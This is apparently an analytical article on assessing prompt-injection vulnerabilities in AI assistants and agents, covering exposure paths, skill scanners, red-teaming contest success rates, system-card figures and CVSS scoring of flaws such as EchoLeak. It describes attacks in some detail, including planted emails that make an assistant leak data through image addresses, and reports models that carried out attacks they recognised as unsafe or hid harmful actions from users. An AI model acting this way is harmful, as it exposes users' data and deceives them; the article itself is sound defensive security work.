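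Anyone who can send an invitation can put text in a user's calendar, and creating an event can send a message to anyone else who can see it. Both are easy to miss because the calendar looks like the user's own data and creating an event looks like a change to the user's own account. The company's settings determine whether other people can see new events, so two customers with the same version of Gemini could have had different exposure. The attack could also create deceptive events, which would do harm even at a company whose settings kept new events private.

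The same difficulty arises wherever a model can write data. In another case in the article, researchers at the security company Praetorian got assistants to put their hidden system prompts into form fields. They warned that information could leak through any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to, however well the developer has secured the chat window.

In July 2026 the security company Rein Security reported a chain of vulnerabilities in a retailer's shopping assistant (SecurityInfoWatch, *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, 2026). The retailer filtered what customers typed into the chat box, but the search field lacked the same filtering. Anyone who tested only the chat box could reasonably have concluded that the filter worked.

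The retailer's case also involved five stages, and rating each stage separately can understate what an attacker gains from the whole chain. At the CVE Program's July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys called for CVE records to describe how vulnerabilities combine, because a weakness that looks minor alone can be significant as part of an attack.

A developer can look for missed routes by recording the model's complete input for a sample of requests, including everything the software adds, and tracing each piece back to whoever could have written it. The calendar invitation and the search query would both appear in this record, even if nobody had thought of them as inputs. The method only finds routes that the sampled requests use, so it works best alongside a checklist.

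### When an analyst only suspects a path

People can also see routes that don't exist. Evidence on how often this happens comes from agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and settings that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Users can download skills from public catalogues, and the most popular have millions of downloads. A skill may tell an agent to read web pages or run code without enough care about their source.

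*SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read a whole skill and quote the lines that look dangerous. The scanner flagged 168 of 954 popular skills (17.6%) and reported 289 findings. Three reviewers independently examined the same 100 findings, drawn from 55 skills. A majority confirmed 84 of them, including 68 that all three reviewers confirmed.

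In most of the 16 rejected findings, the scanner had assumed, without support in the skill, that an attacker controlled something, such as an input or a software dependency. The reviewers disagreed about 13 of the 16, so even experts with the full text of a skill can find it hard to tell whether a path begins with an attacker.

The 84% figure measures how often reviewers agreed that the skill had a weakness, not how often the findings would lead to harm in a real deployment. The scanner never runs the skill, and the actual harm depends on the model, the agent's permissions, the required approvals and the text that arrives. In terms of the five steps, the scanner can find a dangerous stretch of a path, but somebody still has to check both ends in each deployment.

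The security company Snyk had used a simpler scanner that flags every route in, and it flagged 326 of the same 954 skills. One of its rules warns about any skill that takes in third-party content, even when reading such content is the skill's purpose. That rule flagged 263 skills and was the only warning for 169. When Mecca and colleagues removed this rule and another broad one about outside dependencies, only 61 skills remained flagged. They call such audits overly broad, which is true if the warnings are treated as verdicts on exposure, but Snyk's warnings are a reasonable list of places to begin the second step.

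Mecca and colleagues also attacked five of the flagged skills in a working coding agent. They gave the agent only the permissions each skill needed and placed the attacks in material the skill would normally read, such as support tickets and web pages. An attack counted as successful only if it had an effect they could verify independently. They ran each attack once with each of six models, before and after applying the patch their system proposed.

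| Fault in the skill | Successes before the patch | Successes after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a logged-in browser session to callers without checking who they are | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Runs web content as commands | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Runs code from an outside contributor | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Inserts part of a request into a command unsafely | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Forwards a login credential to a third party | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
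| Total | 13 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

Whether an attack worked depended heavily on the model. None of the five worked on Claude Sonnet 5, while four worked on Kimi K3 and four on DeepSeek V4 Flash. But Mecca and colleagues chose the five skills deliberately and ran each combination of skill and model only once, so their 13 successes in 30 runs can't be used to estimate how often attacks on flagged skills succeed in general.

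In the transcripts for two of the skills, every model described the planted material as suspicious or unsafe, yet some still carried out the attack. An analyst therefore can't count a model's ability to recognise an attack as a control that prevents it.

The failed patches had a similar problem. One added an instruction to show the user a warning and wait for agreement, which DeepSeek V4 Flash ignored. Another added a prohibition to the skill's troubleshooting section, which two models never consulted because they went straight from loading the skill to running its script. A written instruction works as a control only if the model reads and follows it. Ordinary software that blocked the script until the user clicked a button would have been much harder to bypass.

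### Finding affected deployments at scale

An analyst can check three products by hand, but a flaw in a popular model may affect thousands. One software industry record that could help is the bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. When a component turns out to be vulnerable, a company can search its bills of materials for every product that contains it. An AI bill of materials also lists models and can include the data used to train them.

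A bill of materials mostly helps with the first of the five steps. The accountancy firm can learn from it that its assistant contains the affected release, but the bill doesn't normally record that strangers can send the assistant email or that the assistant can invite guests to events. To be useful for the later steps, the bill would also have to list the assistant's data sources, tools and permissions, and the firm would have to update it whenever an employee connected something new.

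Even the first step is difficult with ordinary software. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat told the CVE Program that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a vulnerable component with the products that contain it. Poor data leads to false alarms that people have to sort out by hand. Olandt recommended package URLs, a standard way of writing a component's name and origin, as a practical improvement.

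A complete bill would still miss products that have the same defect but not the defective component. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 688 software projects for building and running AI systems and 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. They found that separate projects often make the same mistake because they do similar jobs. In LLaMA-Factory, a program for training models, a user could supply the location of a malicious file, and the program would open it unsafely and run the attacker's code. Another program, ms-swift, had the same kind of vulnerability, although it passed the file's location along differently. A search for products containing LLaMA-Factory would not have found the flaw in ms-swift.

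Dong and colleagues therefore built a system that takes a known vulnerability and searches other projects for equivalents. In a test on 20 projects, it reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. This is encouraging for faults in code, where a searcher can follow a value from one function to the next. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions cannot be traced this way, so finding it in another model requires testing that model.

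### Statements about which products are affected

A product can contain a vulnerable component and still be safe, for instance because it never uses the faulty function. Suppliers can report this in a standard format called the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines VEX as indicating the status of a product or component with respect to a vulnerability. The status can be "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation".

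Under guidance from CISA (2022), a VEX document must identify the product, give the vulnerability's identifier and description, and state the product's status for that vulnerability, such as "not affected". It must also record who wrote it and when. Because the format is machine-readable, a company's scanner can filter out products marked "not affected" without anyone asking the supplier.

VEX suits a fault that is present or absent in a given version much better than one that depends on how the customer has set up the product. The library bot's supplier might want to declare the bot "not affected" by the model's flaw, but that would be true only for libraries that keep visitors' text off their pages. The email assistant's supplier might have to say "affected" for customers who allow outside guests and "not affected" for those who don't. A product's status can't show this difference unless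 the supplier also describes the configuration.

Suppliers also need an identifier for the flaw. CISA's guidance allows identifiers other than a CVE ID, so a supplier could refer to an entry in a database of model flaws. But a model's tendency to obey planted text often has no public identifier, for the same reasons that led NVIDIA and OpenAI not to use CVE IDs for model behaviour. Two hundred suppliers could then all know whether their products were affected but have no common record to cite when reporting it.

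The CVE Program tried putting such statements for ordinary components in CVE records, where people already look. Its pilot for suppliers began on 1 April 2026 and was due to run until July, with a formal review planned for August. The participants were Cisco, HeroDevs, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and Siemens, according to *CVE Announce* (2026). Each could add to the CVE record of a vulnerability in somebody else's component, naming its own product, the component, the relationship between them and the product's status.

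In *Increasing Vulnerability Transparency with Supplier-ADP*, Siemens gives the example of CVE-2025-2884, a vulnerability in TPM 2.0, a security component that some Siemens products use. Siemens had already told its customers in its own advisory, but the CVE record didn't show that those products were affected. The pilot let Siemens add this information to the record. Siemens had not yet begun adding products it knew to be unaffected, although it expected this to reduce false alarms. An analyst narrowing down a long list needs those entries as much as the entries for affected products.

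At a workshop in October 2025, the pilot's organisers warned the CVE Program's numbering authorities that supplier statements could produce an unmanageable amount of data, and that competing statements might leave readers unsure which source to trust. Both problems would probably be worse with models. Far more products can depend on a widely used model than on the average component, and two suppliers who tested the same release with different attacks could honestly report different results.

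### What the CVE Program asks of AI companies

The questions about exposure in the CVE Program's pilot for frontier AI companies concern other people's software, but they apply equally to flaws in AI products. The program suggests that a company ask its own model whether an installation that lets untrusted people carry out the attack is "guaranteed or even likely", since such an installation may be possible but uncommon. It also suggests asking whether the same untrusted input could do other, more obvious damage, whether users could protect themselves by changing the configuration or adding a control, and whether the developer should have left the risky function off by default.

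The accountancy firm's supplier would do well to ask the last question. If very few customers need the assistant to invite outside guests without asking, the supplier could turn that ability off for everyone and let those few turn it back on. This would protect customers who never do an exposure analysis.

The Program also recommends that CVE records include the assumptions behind a finding, such as the necessary configuration, whether the attacker has to log in, and what else the installation must contain. This would address the main weakness that reviewers found in SkillSecurer's reports and let each organisation check the assumptions against its own deployment. But following the recommendation is optional, and a company that finds a vulnerability in someone else's product has limited knowledge of how other people use it. Its estimate of what is "likely" may be little more than a guess,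 especially if it comes from a model that was given only the source code.

### Hosted models and fine-tuned copies

The developer of a product built on a hosted model may know only the model's general name, which the provider may later use for a newer release. A bill of materials that lists only the general name would not show this change, so an accurate statement of "not affected" could become false without the developer changing anything. Recording a dated release helps if the provider offers one and keeps it unchanged.

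Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recognise that defenders often have little or no view of the systems behind the AI components they use, and recommend recording and justifying the security assumptions made about each component. The accountancy firm's supplier might record that the model will sometimes follow instructions in an email. A new report of the model doing so would then not change the supplier's analysis, which never relied on the model to refuse. If the supplier had instead assumed that the model would always refuse, it would know from the report that it had to review its analysis.

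Anyone can download a model whose weights are public, fine-tune it on their own data and release the result under a new name. If the bill of materials gives only the new name, a search for the original model misses the copy. Recording the parent model would let the search find the copy, but wouldn't show whether the copy has the flaw. Further training can weaken the flaw, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, so the copy's developer has to test for it. Unrelated models can't be assumed safe either, because attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another.

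With a hosted model, the knowledge needed for the five steps is split between the provider and its customers. The provider knows which customers use the affected release but usually can't see who writes the text they send or what their software does with the answers. Customers can find out both, but may not know which release they are using or that anyone has found a flaw in it. An accurate verdict therefore requires the provider to complete the first step and each customer to complete the other four.

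## How reliably must an attack work before it counts?

The accountancy firm can tell from the open path that a planted email could make its assistant send client data to a stranger through the calendar, but not how often this would happen. The model might obey such an email nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

The usual measure of reliability is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal under stated conditions. No fixed rate determines whether an attack counts. An attack that works once in a thousand tries is serious if the attacker can easily try ten thousand times, but much less serious if each try takes a month to prepare. Published rates also depend heavily on how the test was run, so two accurate figures for the same model can be as far apart as 11% and 81%.

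### What a success rate measures

Much of the recent evidence comes from red-teaming contests, in which people attack AI systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario gave an agent an innocent task, such as checking for urgent email, and let the participant write one piece of the material the agent would read. The participant's goal might be to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

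Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% success rate. Opus 4.5 hid the action in under a quarter of cases, so it must have taken it in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline success rate. The accountancy firm should use the rate of harmful actions, because its clients' data has gone whether or not the assistant reports it.

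The choice of denominator matters just as much. Participants could try an attack and submit it for judging only if the response looked promising. Of their 67,634 submissions, 12.8% succeeded. Quoting that figure would make the same models look four times as vulnerable.

Participants also had information that a real attacker would usually lack. They could see the agent's whole conversation up to that point, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that have a single turn to work. This is fair given how much the participants knew, but less fair given their skill. The average includes many failed attempts by beginners, so a practised attacker could do better.

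Finally, a success rate applies to a model with particular settings and safeguards. Most models in the contest ran without the step-by-step reasoning that users can switch on. When Dziemian and colleagues later reran a set of attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked with reasoning off and 30% with it on. Safeguards outside the model can make a larger difference. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan material before the model plans its next step, and fixed rules about which web addresses the agent can open. The rate for the model alone overstates the danger in a product with such safeguards, and the product's rate understates the danger for a developer who uses the same model without them.

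### From one try to many

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the result of one try has no bearing on the next. All n tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
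| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the deployment. A stranger can email the accountancy firm's assistant several times a day. If the same attack could only arrive inside a supplier's monthly statement, the attacker would get 12 tries a year, and a 1% success rate per try would give about an 11% chance of at least one success in that year.

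An attacker can also try many targets once each. If a message that works 1% of the time is sent to 10,000 exposed inboxes, the assistant's supplier should expect about 100 breaches. Each user's risk is still small, so users and the supplier can reasonably disagree about how urgent the flaw is.

An attack that fails in every test may still work occasionally. If the true success rate is 1%, 300 independent tries will all fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300). A tester who sees no successes in 300 tries can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Three divided by the number of failed tries approximates this upper limit, but is too crude for very small samples.

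The firm can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. Suppose it expects 1,000 tries a year and will tolerate a 5% chance that any succeed. The success rate per try must then be no higher than about 0.005%. A tester would need about 58,000 tries without a success to demonstrate a rate that low. The firm would do better to require approval for calendar events with outside guests than to try to prove that the model will never follow instructions in a planted email.

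### Where independence fails

The expected number of breaches is 100 whether or not the tries are independent, but the spread around it depends on independence. If the results are independent, the number will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that all 10,000 inboxes share one filter, which has a 1% chance of missing the message, and that the model always obeys the message if it gets through. The average is still 100, but the attacker has a 1% chance of breaching all 10,000 inboxes and a 99% chance of breaching none.

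Repeated attempts against one target can also fail for the same reason. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the effect of repeated attacks on agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used AgentDojo, a public test suite that simulates office, travel, chat and banking software. CAISI chose five harmful tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient to stealing and deleting a user's files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate across the five tasks was 57% after one attempt at each and 80% after 25.

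If each try had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The chance of success probably differed between tasks. For example, suppose four tasks each had a 71% chance per try and a fifth could never succeed. The average success rate would be 57% after one try and 80% after 25, because the first four tasks would almost certainly have succeeded by then and the fifth would still have failed.

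For this reason, an average success rate across tasks is a poor basis for a severity rating. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, since both the harms and the success rates vary widely. Getting the agent to run a malicious script worked often and could enable many other attacks. Large-scale file theft worked much less often, but CAISI warns against neglecting it because so much data would be lost.

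Attempts also stop being independent when people react to them. An attacker may learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, while a defender may block the sender after the tenth strange email, which ends the series. If the software is set to always pick the most likely next token, sending the same text again should produce much the same result, so only a reworded attack counts as a new attempt.

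### Attackers who adapt to the target

In the same CAISI work, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks tailored to this model, using a random subset of the tasks in the simulated office. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings.

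Anyone relying on the 11% would have badly misjudged the model. A low success rate for old attacks may mean that a model has become robust, or only that its developer has dealt with those attacks. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* similarly says that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. Adapting doesn't always help the attacker, though. According to SecurityWeek, adaptive attacks had a higher success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases.

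Contests capture adaptation fairly well because participants see the model's responses and revise their attacks. In the 2026 contest, successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. It faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly. With that many attempts, by the arithmetic above, a scenario in which nobody succeeded could still have had a true success rate of nearly 1%.

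An earlier, larger contest suggests how far a crowd's average success rate can fall below an expert's chances. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models. A little over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%, and every model failed at least once on every type of harmful behaviour. When the organisers reran a selected set of attacks, the success rate on most models was close to 100% within ten queries.

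Both figures are accurate. The 3.4% covers every attempt, however poor, while the figure near 100% is closer to what an attacker could expect with a collection of proven attacks. The second figure is more relevant to severity once working attacks have spread. But both figures are for models from 2025, and developers have since trained newer ones heavily against prompt injection.

### Rates in recent system cards

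In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a new model. Several now include prompt-injection rates. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 come from Digital Applied (2026), which summarised Anthropic's card. The OpenAI figures come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Google's results come from Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026).

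| Model | Test | Tries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
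| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's selected attacks | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's benchmark | Not given | 0.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's benchmark | Not given | 0% |

The results for Opus 4.6 show why giving a model one overall rate can mislead. The model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but failed often when it operated a graphical interface. The results are also another example of tries that aren't independent. At 17.8% per try, the formula predicts a 79% chance of success after eight tries, but reaching that level took about 200.

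The 0.41% for Fable 5 could be the share of individual attempts that succeeded, in which case 200 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 56% of the time. It could also be the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, which would make Fable 5 far more robust. Under either reading, its rate was about a fifth of Opus 4.8's on the same test.

Argon's 0.7% in the table is about a twelfth of Astra's 8.5%, but the two figures may not be comparable. OpenAI counts a scenario as lost if any of 15 tries succeeds. If Argon's figure is a rate for single tries, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed about 10% of the time, which is slightly worse than Astra's result. The two companies may also have used different editions of Gray Swan's attacks. The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complained more generally that Google's safety report on the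 model often gave scores without enough context to interpret them.

The improvement looks bigger on OpenAI's own automated attacks than on Gray Swan's. The success rate of OpenAI's attacks fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, while the success rate of Gray Swan's over 15 tries fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The number of tries explains little of this difference, because if the tries were independent, Gray Swan's rates would correspond to 2.1% and 0.6% per try, which is a similar drop. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and tested it with the same family of attacks. Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to attacks from outside, although OpenAI says Astra had safeguards enabled in that test and doesn't specify what Sol had.

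Carbon's 0% is an impressive result on a known set of attacks. If Google used as many attacks as OpenAI did (1,810) and tried each one once, zero successes would rule out a success rate above about 0.17% on similar attacks. This limit would not apply to attacks developed specifically for Carbon. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers have already broken defences whose developers had reported 0%.

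### Whether an attack works on another model

Attack text often works on models other than the one its author tested. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to automatically generate text that also got commercial chatbots to produce what they had been trained to refuse. Those chatbots are long obsolete, and the 2026 contest provides much more relevant evidence about agents.

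After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 of its models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The success rates for most models were far higher than in the contest because every attack in the set had already worked at least once.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks tend to carry over from robust models to weaker ones, but not the other way round. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded between 25% and 64% of the time on more vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

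Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on robust models exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that an attack good enough to beat the hardest target will usually beat easier ones. The sample is also only 44 attacks, so a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. And an attack doesn't always work a second time, even on its original model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again, so an attack that works 50% of the time on another company's model may be little or no less reliable there than on the original.

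There is less evidence about later versions of the same model. The set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison somewhat favours the successor, because up to 369 of the attacks (nine for each of 41 scenarios) were included because they had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 had worked on that model again, the rest would have succeeded on it about 36% of the time, so most of the improvement appears to be real. Still, an upgrade alone is a poor reason to close a report, because the old attacks worked about one time in six on the new version.

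The contest results can't show how often attacks that work on a model also work on a fine-tuned copy, because the contest included SecAlign 70B, a version of Meta's Llama that Meta fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, but not the original Llama model. A developer with a fine-tuned copy can measure this by running each attack that worked on the original several times on both models and comparing the success rates.

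All these reruns changed only the model, not the agent's task, its tools or the place where the attacker's text appeared. A high transfer rate is therefore evidence that the second model will follow instructions in similar text in a similar situation, but not that any particular product is exposed. Even if an attack transferred perfectly to the library bot's model, the bot would still have no secrets to reveal and no way to send them.

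An attack can still work when it is moved to a different product. CAISI's attacks on the simulated office also worked in the banking and travel settings, and in the 2026 contest a group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When somebody breaks a robust model, developers who use weaker ones have good reason to test their own products, so one report may need to reach several companies. A failed transfer is much weaker evidence about a model's security than a successful one. None of the attacks transferred from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, yet participants who wrote attacks for Opus 4.5 succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios.

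## What do the usual software severity scales say about such a flaw?

Attack success rates vary with the model, the task and the attacker, but a published vulnerability usually has a single severity score, and many readers look only at that score. It normally comes from CVSS, which predates AI assistants. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good test of how well CVSS applies to planted instructions, because two organisations scored it separately, one at 9.3 and the other at 7.5.

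### An email that nobody had to open

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security privately told Microsoft that an outsider could use it to steal a company's data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email, which the employee never has to open. Later the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with relevant company documents. It then follows instructions in the email and puts sensitive details from the documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically loads the image, which sends the details to the attacker's server.

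The attack got past a classifier that looks for planted instructions, a filter that removes outside links, and a list of approved sites for images. An earlier version worked only if the employee clicked a link, but the final version was "zero-click", meaning that no click was needed. When Aim made the attack public, Goldman (2025) reported that it was the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

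Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. According to Aim, neither company knew of any customer who had lost data.

### Two scores from one formula

A CVSS 3.1 base score combines the answers to eight questions, and nearly every answer has a fixed weight. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the answers behind both EchoLeak scores. Microsoft, the CVE Numbering Authority for its own products, issued the 9.3. The 7.5 came from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a NIST service that adds scores and other details to CVE records. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the scores the same way.

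| Question | Microsoft's answer | NVD's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: where can the attacker be? | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Interaction by another user | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope: does the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component's own area of control? | Changed | Unchanged |
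| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Loss of integrity | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Loss of availability | None (0) | None (0) |

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* turn these answers into a score. The first four weights produce an exploitability figure, which is the same for both organisations:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The weights for the three kinds of loss combine into a single figure, L:

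L = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

With Microsoft's answers, L = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568. When the scope has changed, the impact figure is

7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)^15 = 4.717

and the score is

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

With NVD's answers, L is simply 0.56. When the scope is unchanged, the impact figure is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, and the score is

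3.595 + 3.887 = 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

CVSS rounds scores up to one decimal place and caps them at 10. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical, and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high. A company that promises to deal with critical vulnerabilities within days and high ones within a month could therefore apply either deadline to EchoLeak, depending on which score its software imported.

Two answers differ, and changing them one at a time shows how much each contributes.

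| | No loss of integrity | Low loss of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points and integrity for the other 0.7. There is no public explanation of Microsoft's integrity rating, but a plausible reason is that the attacker also controlled part of the answer the employee saw, including whether Copilot mentioned the planted email as a source.

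### Where the vulnerable system ends

The scope question depends on what CVSS calls a security authority, the mechanism that controls who can access what. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, gives applications, operating systems and sandboxes as examples. If a flaw in one component harms something under a different authority, the scope has changed.

EchoLeak's scope can defensibly be scored as either unchanged or changed. Copilot, the mailbox and the files all belong to Microsoft 365, and Copilot could read only what the employee's account could read, so arguably a single authority governs them all and the scope is unchanged. But employees also use their mailboxes and files without Copilot. FIRST treats a database as part of an application's scope if only that application uses it, which implies that a shared mailbox is separate. This rule supports Microsoft's answer that the scope changed,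 as does FIRST's informal description of a scope change as harm that crosses a trust boundary.

For AI agents in general, the scope question can lead to different scores for the same harm. Suppose the accountancy firm could buy its email assistant either from the company that hosts its mailboxes or from an outside supplier. The same planted email would steal the same client files from either product. An analyst could reasonably leave the scope unchanged for the host's assistant, but would almost certainly call it changed for the outside supplier's. With the other answers as NVD gave them, the host's product would score 7.5 and the outside supplier's 8.6.

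CVSS 4.0, defined in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), drops the scope question. Analysts instead rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems affected as a result. EchoLeak has no public 4.0 score, but analysts would probably still disagree, this time about what counts as the vulnerable system. An analyst who counts only Copilot would record the stolen email as a loss in a subsequent system, while one who counts all of Microsoft 365 would record it as a loss in the vulnerable system. Their scores could still differ, but readers could at least see which definition each analyst had used.

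Tenable used version 4.0 for a flaw in the programming assistant Windsurf, CVE-2025-36730, which appears in the CWE listing. Windsurf would follow an instruction that an attacker had put in a file name. Tenable rated all three losses as low in Windsurf and as none in any other system, for a score of 4.6. That seems fair if the assistant can only edit the files of one project, but some programmers will have connected it to a company's servers. FIRST tells analysts to assume a reasonable worst case across different installations, which supports a higher score, but also to include only outcomes that they are confident an attacker can achieve, which supports a lower one.

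### Adjusting the score for one deployment

A base score can't show which deployments a flaw affects. If an attack requires a particular configuration, FIRST tells analysts to assume that configuration when scoring. Finding out whether a deployment is exposed requires tracing the paths from untrusted text to harm. The organisation running the deployment can then include the findings in an environmental score.

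Suppose the supplier of the accountancy firm's assistant answers the CVSS questions about the calendar attack as NVD did for EchoLeak, which gives a base score of 7.5. The firm holds clients' tax records, so it rates confidentiality as highly important, and CVSS multiplies the confidentiality weight by 1.5. A walking club that uses the same assistant for its newsletter rates confidentiality as low in importance, which multiplies the weight by 0.5. Another firm has blocked invitations to outside guests, so the attack can't get any data out.

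| Deployment | Confidentiality weight | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's base score | 0.56 | 3.595 | 7.5 |
| Accountancy firm | 0.56 × 1.5 = 0.84 | 5.393 | 9.3 |
| Walking club | 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28 | 1.798 | 5.7 |
| Firm that blocks outside guests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These differences are larger than the one between Microsoft and NVD, and they reflect how the deployments actually differ. Someone who knows the facts can do the calculation in a few minutes. But FIRST notes that organisations typically publish only base scores, and a company that copies those scores into its queue will treat the accountancy firm's case and the walking club's as equally urgent.

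CVSS 3.1 can also adjust a score for factors that change over time. Microsoft's rating for EchoLeak recorded that working exploit code was unproven (0.91), that an official fix existed (0.95) and that the report was confirmed (1). The adjusted score is 9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 = 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1. The 8.1 reasonably describes how bad the flaw had been, but Microsoft had already fixed the service for every customer by the day of publication, so nobody still had to act on it.

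### What complexity means when the attack is a sentence

GitLab was much less alarmed by CVE-2024-3303, the flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private issue. It rated the attack complexity as high, required the attacker to have an ordinary account, and required some action by another user. It also rated the losses of both confidentiality and integrity as high, with the scope unchanged. The score works out as follows:

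Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 1.182

Impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.177

Score: 1.182 + 5.177 = 6.36, which rounds up to 6.4.

With low complexity, the score would have been 7.3, so the complexity rating alone lowered the vulnerability's severity from high to medium. The public record doesn't explain that rating, and GitLab restricts access to the underlying reports.

The complexity of a written attack could mean, among other things, the skill needed to write it. EchoLeak took expert researchers some time to develop, but anyone could then have copied their email. CVSS 3.1 rightly disregards this kind of difficulty. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows the target well, and to rate complexity as low if the attack can be repeated successfully, however much knowledge it takes.

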